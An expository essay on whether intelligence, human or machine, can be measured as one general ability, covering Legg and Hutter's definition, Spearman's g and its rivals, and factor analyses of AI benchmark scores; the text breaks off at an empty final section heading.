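# Can intelligence be measured as one general ability? The case against generality-based definitions of machine intelligence

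## What a single measure of intelligence has to specify

A general measure of intelligence is a rule that gives any person, animal or machine a single number for how intelligent it is. Psychologists have used such numbers for people since the early 1900s, and computer scientists have since proposed some that would also cover machines. People who discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with several competing definitions) often assume that ability at many different tasks adds up to one quantity. Critics in both psychology and computer science doubt this.

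Systems are hard to rank by intelligence when their abilities differ enough. Take a chess program, a plumber and a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text and answers in writing). The chess program beats every living human at chess and can do nothing else. The plumber can trace a leak in a house she has never entered, but plays chess badly. The language model drafts contracts and computer code on request but cannot hold a wrench. It is not obvious which is the most intelligent, and more facts about them would not help much, because the answer depends on how they are scored. The table below gives invented scores from 0 to 100 on three tasks, followed by three averages of those scores.

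| | Chess | Plumbing | Writing | Equal weights | Chess counts double | Writing counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Plumber | 20 | 90 | 50 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Language model | 40 | 10 | 90 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 57.5 |

The plumber ranks first with equal weights, the chess program if chess counts double, and the language model if writing counts double, even though the abilities of each stay the same.

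### Agents, environments and rewards

To compare such different things, researchers need terms that do not assume a human body or education. They usually borrow these terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and a task is an environment with a stated goal.

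In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the scheme with a small gambling game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses correctly wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The environment is the coins and whatever tosses them and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

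With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, against about 33 cents for random guessing. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. The player who always guesses "one" then averages 18 cents a round, while a player who keeps count and switches to "two" approaches 81 cents. These two players would score almost the same in the fair game, so whether a test distinguishes them depends on which version of the game it includes.

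A tester can also use rewards to set a goal for an agent that understands no language, as a trainer does with a dog. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent may then do badly either because it cannot solve the problem or because it has not yet worked out what the problem is, and that the score does not distinguish between these causes.

### Five choices

Anyone who wants a single score for intelligence has to decide which tasks count. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with the world champion Garry Kasparov. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. A test of ordinary chess would miss this difference. Borrowing tasks from human intelligence tests doesn't solve the problem, because those tests rely on assumptions about the person taking them. Skill at mental arithmetic,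 for example, is some evidence of a person's intelligence but almost no evidence of a computer's. A machine could also consist of a separate routine for each familiar type of question, and get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless at anything else.

Choosing tasks also means choosing a scale for scoring them, including what level of performance earns full marks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play far better. He would therefore score near the top of a scale that ends at the best human, but not of one that ends at the best machine.

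A single measure must also specify how much weight each task gets, which decided the winner in the table. Legg and Hutter concede that a truly objective comparison of human intelligence scores may be impossible because different cultures value different abilities. Giving every task equal weight is also a choice, and it doesn't work for a measure that covers infinitely many tasks. Any equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total, so some tasks must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, while other proposals favour tasks that people pay for.

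Less obviously, a measure must also specify what counts as part of the agent. It seems natural to test the plumber together with her hands, less so with her toolbox, and less still with the colleague she phones when she is stuck. For AI systems the question arises in every test, because a model works through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and interface. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In September 2026 its operator, ARC Prize, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. OpenAI had made a similar point about an earlier model that July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores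 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One can read the higher figures as a better measurement of the same agent or as the measurement of a larger agent, and we cannot tell from the scores alone which reading is right.

The measure also has to specify whether the reward belongs to the agent or the environment. Legg and Hutter put it in the environment, although pain and pleasure arise inside a person and it might seem more accurate to put the reward inside the agent too. They note that an agent with full control over its own reward could give itself the maximum, which would make the measure meaningless.

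The tester must also decide how much help and experience to allow. The plumber has completed an apprenticeship, and the language model has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The tester has to choose whether the score should reflect what each can do now or what each could learn to do from an equal start. Legg and Hutter raise the same problem when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that the adult would know to avoid, so the answer depends on how long the test lasts.

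Their numerical example shows how the ranking of two agents can depend on when the test ends. One agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. The other spends 80 rounds exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, their totals are 90 and 36. After n rounds, for n of at least 80, the totals are 0.9n and n − 64, so the explorer catches up at round 640 and leads after that. A tester who stops at round 500 will therefore rank the two agents in the opposite order from one who stops at round 1,000.

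Last, the measure has to specify how to combine the results. The table used ordinary averages, in which a high score on one task makes up for a low score on another. In a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, low scores reduce the result much more. With writing still counting double, the language model's lead of 57.5 to 52.5 over the plumber becomes a deficit of about 42 to 46, and the chess program falls to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against definitions of AGI that rely on the arithmetic mean, since a few narrow strengths can raise the average while serious gaps remain.

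### Two traditions

Psychologists used data to make these choices. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test from 30 short everyday tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and compared each child with others of the same age. The results predicted success at school fairly well. The theory of a general factor comes from a paper by the British psychologist Charles Spearman, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). The theory is based on a finding called the positive manifold, which is that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, so people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best accounts for those correlations. In this tradition, psychologists choose the tasks in their test batteries, and the pattern of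 scores in the people tested determines how strongly each test bears on g. An IQ score then places a person relative to other people. This kind of comparison works less well for machines, whose abilities can differ by orders of magnitude and change with each advance in technology.

The other tradition begins with what the word ought to mean and derives a measure from that. Its best-known measure is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Legg and Hutter also collected other people's definitions to show that their starting point was mainstream. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They find three recurring features. Intelligence belongs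 to an individual that interacts with an environment, it involves success at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different objectives and environments. They summarize these features by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The collection supports this summary, but unevenly. Several AI researchers come very close to it. David Fogel, for example, refers to adaptive behaviour that meets goals in a range of environments, and Ben Goertzel refers to complex goals in complex environments. The word "goal" occurs in 9 of the 18 definitions by AI researchers (one of which is Legg and Hutter's own), in 2 of the 35 by psychologists and in none of the 18 collective ones. Definitions from psychologists and dictionaries focus more on learning, reasoning and adapting to new situations. These can all be described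 as means to goals, but that description is Legg and Hutter's interpretation.

The summary also fits the views of people who disagree about whether intelligence is one general ability. The psychologist Anne Anastasi held that intelligence is a composite of several functions rather than a single ability. Arthur Jensen held that it is a general factor that runs through all types of performance. Legg and Hutter count both definitions as compatible with their own, and they are probably right, since a phrase like "a wide range of environments" doesn't specify which environments count, how to weight them, or whether success in them comes from one ability or many. The popularity of the informal idea is therefore weak evidence for any particular measure. Legg and Hutter themselves grant that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

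### Cause, definition and use

Disputes about general intelligence often run together three claims:

- A general ability exists, and it causes people or machines to do well or badly at many tasks.
- Someone can define a general measure precisely enough that every system gets a definite score.
- Such a measure is useful, for instance to predict performance or to guide research.

An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. The psychologists Kovacs and Conway (2019) reject the idea that a general ability causes the correlations between tests. In their view, g results from those correlations. They compare it with socioeconomic status, an index that summarises income, education and social standing but does not cause anyone to earn a high income. Yet they regard IQ and g as useful indices for several practical purposes, including predicting important life outcomes.

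Legg and Hutter defend a definition of intelligence that does not assume a common cause. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including capacities that humans lack. Their formula cannot be used as a test in its current form because no computer program can calculate its weights exactly. They accept this and leave the approximation to later work.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) more bluntly separates defining intelligence from showing that it exists. If intelligence is a natural kind (a category that exists in nature whatever we call it), the paper's formula is supposed to measure it. If not, the formula is still supposed to measure a real physical quantity with explanatory value. That explanatory value needs evidence, because it is easy to define a real quantity, such as a person's height multiplied by their shoe size.

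Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) apply a version of the argument directly to AI testing in *On the Measure of a Model*. They would keep generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, but drop the assumptions that there is a fixed list of important tasks and an underlying trait called intelligence. In their thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance over all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third assumes that skill at each sport comes from a hidden "athletic intelligence", and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

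I don't think the robot example supports the argument much, because incompatible demands would be just as much of a problem for the successful engineer, and that engineer's robot also relies on a representation shared across the sports.

The independence they want follows more simply from the definition, because an average over tasks contains no term for a hidden trait. But the average still depends on a distribution over tasks, so somebody has to choose how much weight each task gets.

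Objections to a definition's usefulness can also leave the definition itself intact. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a scope of all computable environments is infeasible because no agent with finite resources could perform strongly across all of them. If they are right, a top score is a poor target for engineers, but the scale could still be well defined, just as a stopwatch works even though nobody will ever run 100 metres in zero seconds.

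A single measure of intelligence has to specify the tasks, their weights, the boundary of the agent, the help allowed and the rule for combining scores. Critics argue that the concept of intelligence doesn't determine these choices, so the measure's designers have to make them, and that different but equally defensible choices can reverse the ranking. Many critics also dispute that a single ability lies behind the scores, in people or in machines.

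## Why human test scores rise and fall together

The main evidence that people have a general mental ability is that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. Someone with an above-average vocabulary, for example, will probably also be above average at mentally rotating shapes, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) says that hundreds of studies have found this pattern and calls it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. Researchers disagree about what causes it.

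Correlations run from −1 to 1. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average on one test score about half a standard deviation above average on the other. If they correlate at 0, a score on one doesn't help predict the score on the other.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman gathered some of the evidence for his 1904 paper in his own house. He tested the 24 oldest children from a village school in Berkshire, England, measuring how small a difference each could detect between two tones, two shades of grey or two weights. He then compared the results with ratings of their intelligence. At a school that prepared boys for Harrow, an elite private school, he also had examination results. The table shows the correlations he observed at the preparatory school. The figures for pitch and music come from only 22 boys, all of whom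 took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. They also shrink fairly steadily from the top left of the table to the bottom right, which Spearman found even more striking.

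A single common factor would produce this kind of gradient. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and if nothing else links the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. If classics has a loading of 0.9, mathematics 0.8 and music 0.7, classics and music should correlate at 0.63 (Spearman observed 0.63), classics and mathematics at 0.72 (observed 0.70), and mathematics and music at 0.56 (observed 0.51).

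Spearman also claimed that what the sensory tests have in common is the same as what different kinds of intelligence have in common. In the village school, the sensory results and the intelligence ratings correlated at only 0.38 on average. Measurement errors weaken correlations, so Spearman corrected for them by dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, where 0.55 is how well the intelligence ratings agreed with each other and 0.25 is how well the sensory results did. The result was slightly more than 1, and a similar calculation for the preparatory school gave 1.04. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so these figures are a sign that such corrections are unreliable with a few dozen children. Spearman averaged them with the results of a second method and concluded that the true value was 1.

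He was more careful about what the common factor might be. He attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and wrote that the theory needed much more evidence before anyone could accept it as a general principle. Most of the rival explanations that came later are compatible with the phrase "or group of Functions".

### How to extract a general factor

To extract a general factor, a psychologist starts with a table of scores that has a row for each person and a column for each test. She rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts every test on the same scale. She then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests and arranges the results in a square grid called the correlation matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1 because each test correlates perfectly with itself.

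The next step is to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, called the first principal component. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would increase the variation. The variance of this sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the first eigenvalue of the matrix.

If four tests all correlate at 0.5, the first component gives them equal weights. Each weight is 1/2, because the squared weights must add up to 1. The four tests contribute 1/4 each to the variance of the weighted sum, for a total of 1, and the 12 ordered pairs of different tests contribute 1/4 × 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. The first eigenvalue is therefore 2.5. The four rescaled tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 62.5% of it and the other three account for 12.5% each. With n tests that all correlate at r, the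 first eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r.

The same procedure gives a first eigenvalue of about 4.1 for the six measures in Spearman's table, or 68% of the variance. That is above the typical range for people, which Krakauer (2026) puts at 40–60% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper that applies the technique to AI models.

Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, which separates the variance the tests share from the variance unique to each. In the example with four tests, it gives every test a loading of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), so the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. The first component accounts for more because it also includes some of the variance unique to each test.

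A single factor was too simple an explanation. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing the general factor with several independent "primary mental abilities". But these abilities also correlated with each other, so he revised the theory. Many psychologists now use a hierarchy, with individual tests at the bottom, broad abilities such as verbal or spatial skill in the middle, and the general factor, g, at the top to account for the correlations between the broad abilities. Kovacs and Conway note that one can usually also describe the data without g by letting the broad abilities correlate.

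They also point out that extracting g adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. If every correlation in a matrix is positive, it follows mathematically that there is a general factor on which every test has a positive loading, whatever causes the correlations.

### Thomson's independent elements

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise without a general ability. In his model, the mind contains many independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test uses a random sample of them.

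Suppose there are 1,000 elements. The strength of each varies from person to person with a variance of 1, and strength in one element doesn't predict strength in another. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the elements it uses. If each test uses a random half of the elements, its scores have a variance of 500. Any two tests share about 250 elements, so their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is about 250. Their expected correlation is therefore 250/500, or 0.5. Four such tests have the same expected correlation matrix as the four tests above, so the first eigenvalue is again 2.5 and the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance.

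The correlation doesn't depend on a hidden general ability made up of the elements that all the tests share. About one element in 16 will end up in all four tests by chance, but with 20 tests, fewer than one in a million would appear in all of them, and the expected correlation would still be 0.5.

Thomson's model can also reproduce the gradient in Spearman's table. If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. Tests that use 81% and 49% of the elements should therefore correlate at 0.63, as they would if their loadings on a general ability were 0.9 and 0.7. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical result that no statistical method can distinguish sampling models from models with a general ability.

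The objections to Thomson's model therefore rely on other evidence. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, listed three that Arthur Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck had raised:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few elements.
- Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
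- Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared elements should impair many.

The first two objections assume that one can tell by looking at a test how many elements it uses and which ones. The third is more serious for Thomson, but it is also a problem for anyone who believes people use one general ability for every test.

### Abilities that help each other grow

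Van der Maas and colleagues explain the positive manifold by the way abilities strengthen each other as they develop. For example, better short-term memory helps a child work out better strategies, which let the child use that memory more efficiently. They call this mutualism and compare the mind to a lake. Suppose a survey found that lakes with cleaner water also tended to have more kinds of plants and animals. A statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but the correlations might exist because the parts of a lake affect each other.

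In their model, each ability grows according to this equation, where the sum covers all the other abilities j:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from the other abilities, given limits such as the speed of the relevant parts of the brain. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at Kᵢ plus a contribution from each of the others.

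Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limits K independently, with an average of 3, and set every M to 0.05. The average ability then levels off at 12, with 3 coming from its own limit and 9 from the other 15 abilities (15 × 0.05 × 12). If someone's limit for one ability is one unit higher, that ability ends up about 1.14 units higher and each of the other 15 about 0.19 higher. Together, these small spillovers made the 16 abilities correlate at about 0.5. When the researchers set every M to 0, the correlations fell to about 0. They then kept M at 0 but made the limits themselves correlate at 0.5, as a common cause would, and the abilities again correlated at about 0.5. A single-factor model fitted the results of both this simulation and the mutualism one.

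In the mutualism simulation, people can have the same overall score for different reasons. One may have an unusually high limit for memory, another may have an unusually high limit for language, and a third may have no unusually low limits. The general factor does not distinguish between them, but the three need not share the same value of any biological quantity.

The model also fits the fact that test scores from the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18. In the model, a person's final levels depend on the limits, not on the starting levels or the speed of growth, so early differences can disappear.

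However, the simulation assumes that abilities strongly boost each other's growth. Other abilities contribute three-quarters of an ability's average final level (9 of the 12 units), and if every M were above about 0.067, the abilities would grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues describe their starting values, growth rates and limits as fairly arbitrary, and they found similar correlations when they varied M and made about 5% of its values negative. This is good evidence that mutualism could produce a positive manifold, but whether it does so in children depends on how strongly real abilities affect each other.

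### Tests that share some of their processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's model, but it specifies the processes that tests share instead of having tests draw on unspecified processes at random. A test requires some executive processes, which control attention and keep a goal in mind, and some specific processes for material such as words or shapes. Vocabulary and mental rotation tests need different specific processes, but the executive processes they need overlap, so their scores correlate. The theory also accounts for clusters of similar tests. Two verbal tests share specific verbal processes as well, so they correlate more strongly with each other than with a spatial test (Burgoyne, 2022).

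Test scores can produce a general factor even if no single process is used in every test. Suppose there are three independent executive processes, A, B and C. One test uses A and B, another uses B and C, and a third uses A and C. Each pair of tests shares one of its two processes, so if the processes vary equally between people and nothing else affects the scores, every pair correlates at 0.5, and a general factor appears.

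The American psychologist Linda Gottfredson, a prominent defender of g, replied in *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) that the theory supports g theory rather than opposing it. The disagreement is partly about words. If performance on most tests depends mainly on a few executive processes, one could reasonably call the whole set "general intelligence". But one number can't record all the ways a set of processes can vary, and two people with the same g could be weak in different processes.

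### Statistical summary or cause

Krakauer uses "psychometric g" for the statistical regularity and "psychological g" for the single capacity supposed to explain it. Under Thomson's model, mutualism and process overlap, psychometric g exists, at least in a limited form, but psychological g does not.

Kovacs and Conway give the example of a man called John who does well on both vocabulary and mental rotation. The correlation between the tests justifies predicting that someone who beats most people on one will probably beat most people on the other, but it doesn't show that John used the same general ability for both. They argue that showing this requires evidence about what happens inside individuals, and they cite cases in which brain damage impairs verbal ability and leaves spatial ability intact, or the reverse. If John used a single ability for both tests, damage to it should lower both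 scores.

The Flynn effect is the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, scores have risen by as much as 15 points per generation. On tests such as vocabulary and mental arithmetic, they have risen by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If one general ability had risen, all these scores should have risen more evenly.

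Defenders of g can reply that the brain damage and the Flynn effect involve the more specific abilities below g in the hierarchy. Kovacs and Conway accept a similar reply about sex differences in particular abilities but find it less convincing for brain damage. Jensen suggested instead that g reflects something that affects every mental process, such as speed, rather than being a process itself. This avoids the objection about John, because damage to one part of the brain could impair one ability even if a general property such as speed affected all of them. But nobody has found a property that explains most of g. Kovacs and Conway describe the condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, as a promising candidate, though it accounts for only about 10% of the variance in g.

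### What the defenders can show

If g depended on which tests a psychologist happened to choose, different test batteries should produce different general factors. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked this with 436 adults, most of them twins raised apart, their relatives and their spouses. They took 42 tests from three batteries designed by different psychologists. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and visual patterns, and the third was a standard adult IQ test. The general factors from the three batteries correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries.

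These studies are strong evidence that g is not an accident of test selection, at least among conventional tests. They don't show that g is a single cause. In Thomson's model, tests from different batteries correlate as strongly as tests from the same battery if they all sample the same pool of elements. General factors from different batteries would therefore correlate almost perfectly even without a single cause.

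Johnson and colleagues estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They stress that different tests can measure much of the rest reliably, so it isn't just noise. In their study, the tests' loadings on g ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out family relationships from a family tree. Raven's matrices, which many people regard as an especially pure test of g, had a loading of 0.67, although the participants took a slightly modified version.

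Defenders also point out that g predicts performance outside the tests. Kaufman (2012) compared the general factor from cognitive tests with the one from tests of reading, writing and mathematics in two samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people, and found an average correlation of 0.83. In the best-known estimate for jobs, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that such estimates had overcorrected for the narrow range of ability among people already hired, and put the correlation at 0.31. Squaring the two job correlations gives the share of the variation in job performance that ability scores account for, about 26% on the older estimate and 10% on the newer one.

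Even at the lower figure, g is useful to an employer choosing among many applicants. But an index can predict an outcome without being a single cause of it, so this evidence does not help much in deciding between g theory and its rivals.

### Practical and multiple intelligences

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg argued that conventional tests capture mainly analytical or academic intelligence and neglect creative and practical intelligence. To measure practical intelligence, he and his colleagues tested tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from experience without being taught. For instance, a manager might read about a difficult situation at work and rate several possible responses. Sternberg and his colleagues claimed that practical intelligence is distinct from g and predicts success in life at least as well as g does.

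In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), Gottfredson replied that their evidence was far too thin for this claim and that they had ignored extensive research on how well g predicts practical performance. She also rejected the idea that g is merely academic. She had drafted a definition, signed by many other researchers, that described intelligence as "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts" (quoted in Lubinski, 2004).

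A definition can't settle what the tests measure. Sternberg's claim also faces the problem that a test of a manager's tacit knowledge could simply measure how much the manager has learned about managing. A general practical intelligence would, in effect, need its own positive manifold. Researchers would need to find that, among people with the same g, those with good practical judgement in one area also tend to have it in unrelated areas.

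Howard Gardner, another American psychologist, went further in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising and classifying things in nature. His evidence included brain damage that impairs one ability and spares the rest, and people with one extraordinary talent and otherwise ordinary or poor abilities.

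The correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that abilities are independent. In Spearman's table, musical ability correlates with every school subject, at between 0.51 and 0.63. Gardner's objection that written tests favour linguistic and logical skills can't explain this result, because Spearman used a ranking of the boys' musical ability rather than a written test. Among the adults Johnson and colleagues tested, the broad abilities within each battery also correlated positively, at between 0.26 and 0.88.

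In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory by giving 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. They found a large general factor, with substantial loadings for the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests. Some other tests had lower loadings, especially the bodily ones. Gardner's intelligences are therefore not independent, but the results support him on physical skill, which the general factor captures poorly.

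A person can excel at one thing and be unexceptional at another, even though test scores tend to rise and fall together. Spearman noted that the best musician at the preparatory school was far from the top intellectually. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 allows for many such cases, and they are a good reason not to infer one of a person's abilities from another.

### People compared with people

The correlations behind g reflect differences between people. Rescaling sets the average score on every test to 0, so if everyone's scores doubled, the correlations and the general factor would stay the same. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor collision, who would still have abilities and limitations but no longer have a g, because there would be nobody else to differ from.

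People also chose these tests with other people in mind. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. To save time, they also left out the same battery's tests of auditory ability, drawing and aiming. These decisions were reasonable, but the near-perfect agreement between batteries applies only to the kinds of test that psychologists already regard as cognitive.

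A task on which everyone gets the same score can't contribute to g. No one can factor a 200-digit number in their head, so everyone would score zero on a test of this, and the scores would correlate with nothing. The same is true of tasks that everyone finds trivial. The positive manifold therefore can't show that people are good at all possible tasks, or even most of them. The correlations would look the same if people were hopeless at nearly everything a machine might one day have to do, as long as psychologists tested them on tasks that some people do better than others.

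## Whether AI benchmark scores show one general ability

Researchers look for a general factor in AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) as a test. They analyse the scores much as psychologists analyse people's. Most of these studies find that scores on different benchmarks correlate positively (a positive manifold), often more strongly than people's test scores do. These correlations are harder to interpret than those in people, because companies build models partly to do well on the tests, and many models share training data or descend from the same earlier model.

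### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The scores came from 12 tests covering mathematics, common sense, reading comprehension, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Many of the 3,862 models they found were slight variations on each other, so they removed near-duplicates, leaving 591.

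All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73. Ilić and Gignac put the usual average for people at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40–50% for people.

The tests themselves explain part of this difference. They are long, with a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so measurement errors weaken the correlations less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are almost the same test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, a standard part of human test batteries. But the verbal tests in a widely used IQ battery correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow choice of tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

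A single factor did not fit the scores well. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, a weaker factor for reading and knowledge, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor is intelligence or achievement (what a model has already learned). Gignac had argued earlier that an intelligence test requires unfamiliar problems, and it is hard to know what is unfamiliar to a model that has processed a large share of the internet. Ilić and Gignac therefore call the factor "artificial general ability". Krakauer says they concluded that it is achievement, which is a firmer claim than they made.

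Other studies have also mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concludes that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular public ranking, appears to order models by a single characteristic. But the *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a project on evaluating AI, reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number of factors seems to depend partly on which models and tests a researcher includes.

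### Thirty-nine models from 2019 to 2025

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as companies develop new kinds of model. His table covers 39 major models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. He reports that 42% of the cells are filled, although his count of 246 out of 546 gives 45%. The gaps follow a pattern, since early models have no scores on benchmarks that didn't exist yet, and companies rarely run newer models on older benchmarks.

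Only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science). The first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance in these models' scores.

In a wider comparison of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations are positive, and they average 0.82. But HumanEval correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not among the eight.

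### Old models and new models

A sample that mixes old and new models can have a strong general factor even if no such factor exists among models of the same age. The invented scores below show how.

| Model | Generation | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Old | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | Old | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | Old | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | New | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | New | 70 | 80 |
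| 7 | New | 80 | 70 |
| 8 | New | 80 | 80 |

Among the four old models, the correlation between the benchmarks is 0. A model that scores 30 on A is no more likely to score 30 on B than one that scores 20 on A. The correlation is also 0 among the four new models. But across all eight models it is 0.96, because every new model beats every old one on both benchmarks. If four benchmarks all correlated this strongly, the first component would account for 97% of the variance.

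The correlation of 0.96 is real and useful for guessing how an unknown model will do, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks have anything in common except that each generation of models does better on them. Psychologists would have the same problem if they pooled six-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds, because the older children would do better on most tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a similar warning about its own data. It finds a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks' rankings of models. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from the others.

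Krakauer checked how much of his result came from release dates. For each of the five core benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below it. Release dates alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he removed this trend, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71.

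The real scores therefore differ from the invented ones, since models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. This is stronger evidence for a general factor than the original 90%, but removing the effect of release date doesn't remove the effect of size. A larger model can be better at nearly everything than a smaller one from the same month. Anthropic, for instance, announced three versions of Claude 3 together in 2024, from the small Haiku to the large Opus.

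### A rise and fall in the general factor

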